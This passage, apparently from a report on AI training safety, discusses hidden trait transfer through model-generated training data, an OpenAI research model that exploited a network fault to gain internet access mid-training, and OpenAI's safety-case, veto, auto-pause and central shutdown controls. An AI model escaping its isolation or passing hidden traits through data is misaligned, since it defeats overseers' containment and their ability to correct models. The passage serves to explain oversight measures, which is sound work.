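Training data is the hardest to clean. If the faulty model wrote or graded examples for another model, restoring the faulty model does not fix the other one. Removing the visibly bad examples may not be enough. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. A second model, built on the same base model, developed the same preference after training on those numbers, although the filtered data never mentioned owls. A company should therefore record which model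 produced each training example, so it can discard all of a faulty model's output.

### Safety cases before training continues

A model can cause harm before it is released. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model still in training exploited a network fault to gain limited internet access. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

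On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those already used in aviation and nuclear power.

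A safety case differs from a list of passed tests because it has to explain why the tests are sufficient. For GPT-4o, such a document would have had to argue that good ratings from users were evidence of good behaviour, and a critic could have attacked that step directly. The proposal provides for such a critic. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, its isolation of the model and its live monitoring are adequate.
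2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps, and the team must respond.
3. Several senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to halt all related runs.

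The proposal also addresses some of the effects that remain after a rollback. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, including data it generated and answers it graded.

The vetoes make it harder for one enthusiastic team to push a run through, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. As *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express points out, they don't cover deployment inside or outside the company, so they would not have governed the decision to release the GPT-4o update.

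OpenAI has since extended its checks to those later stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research model from producing more output within 35 seconds of a command. The control runs on the computers that serve the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.
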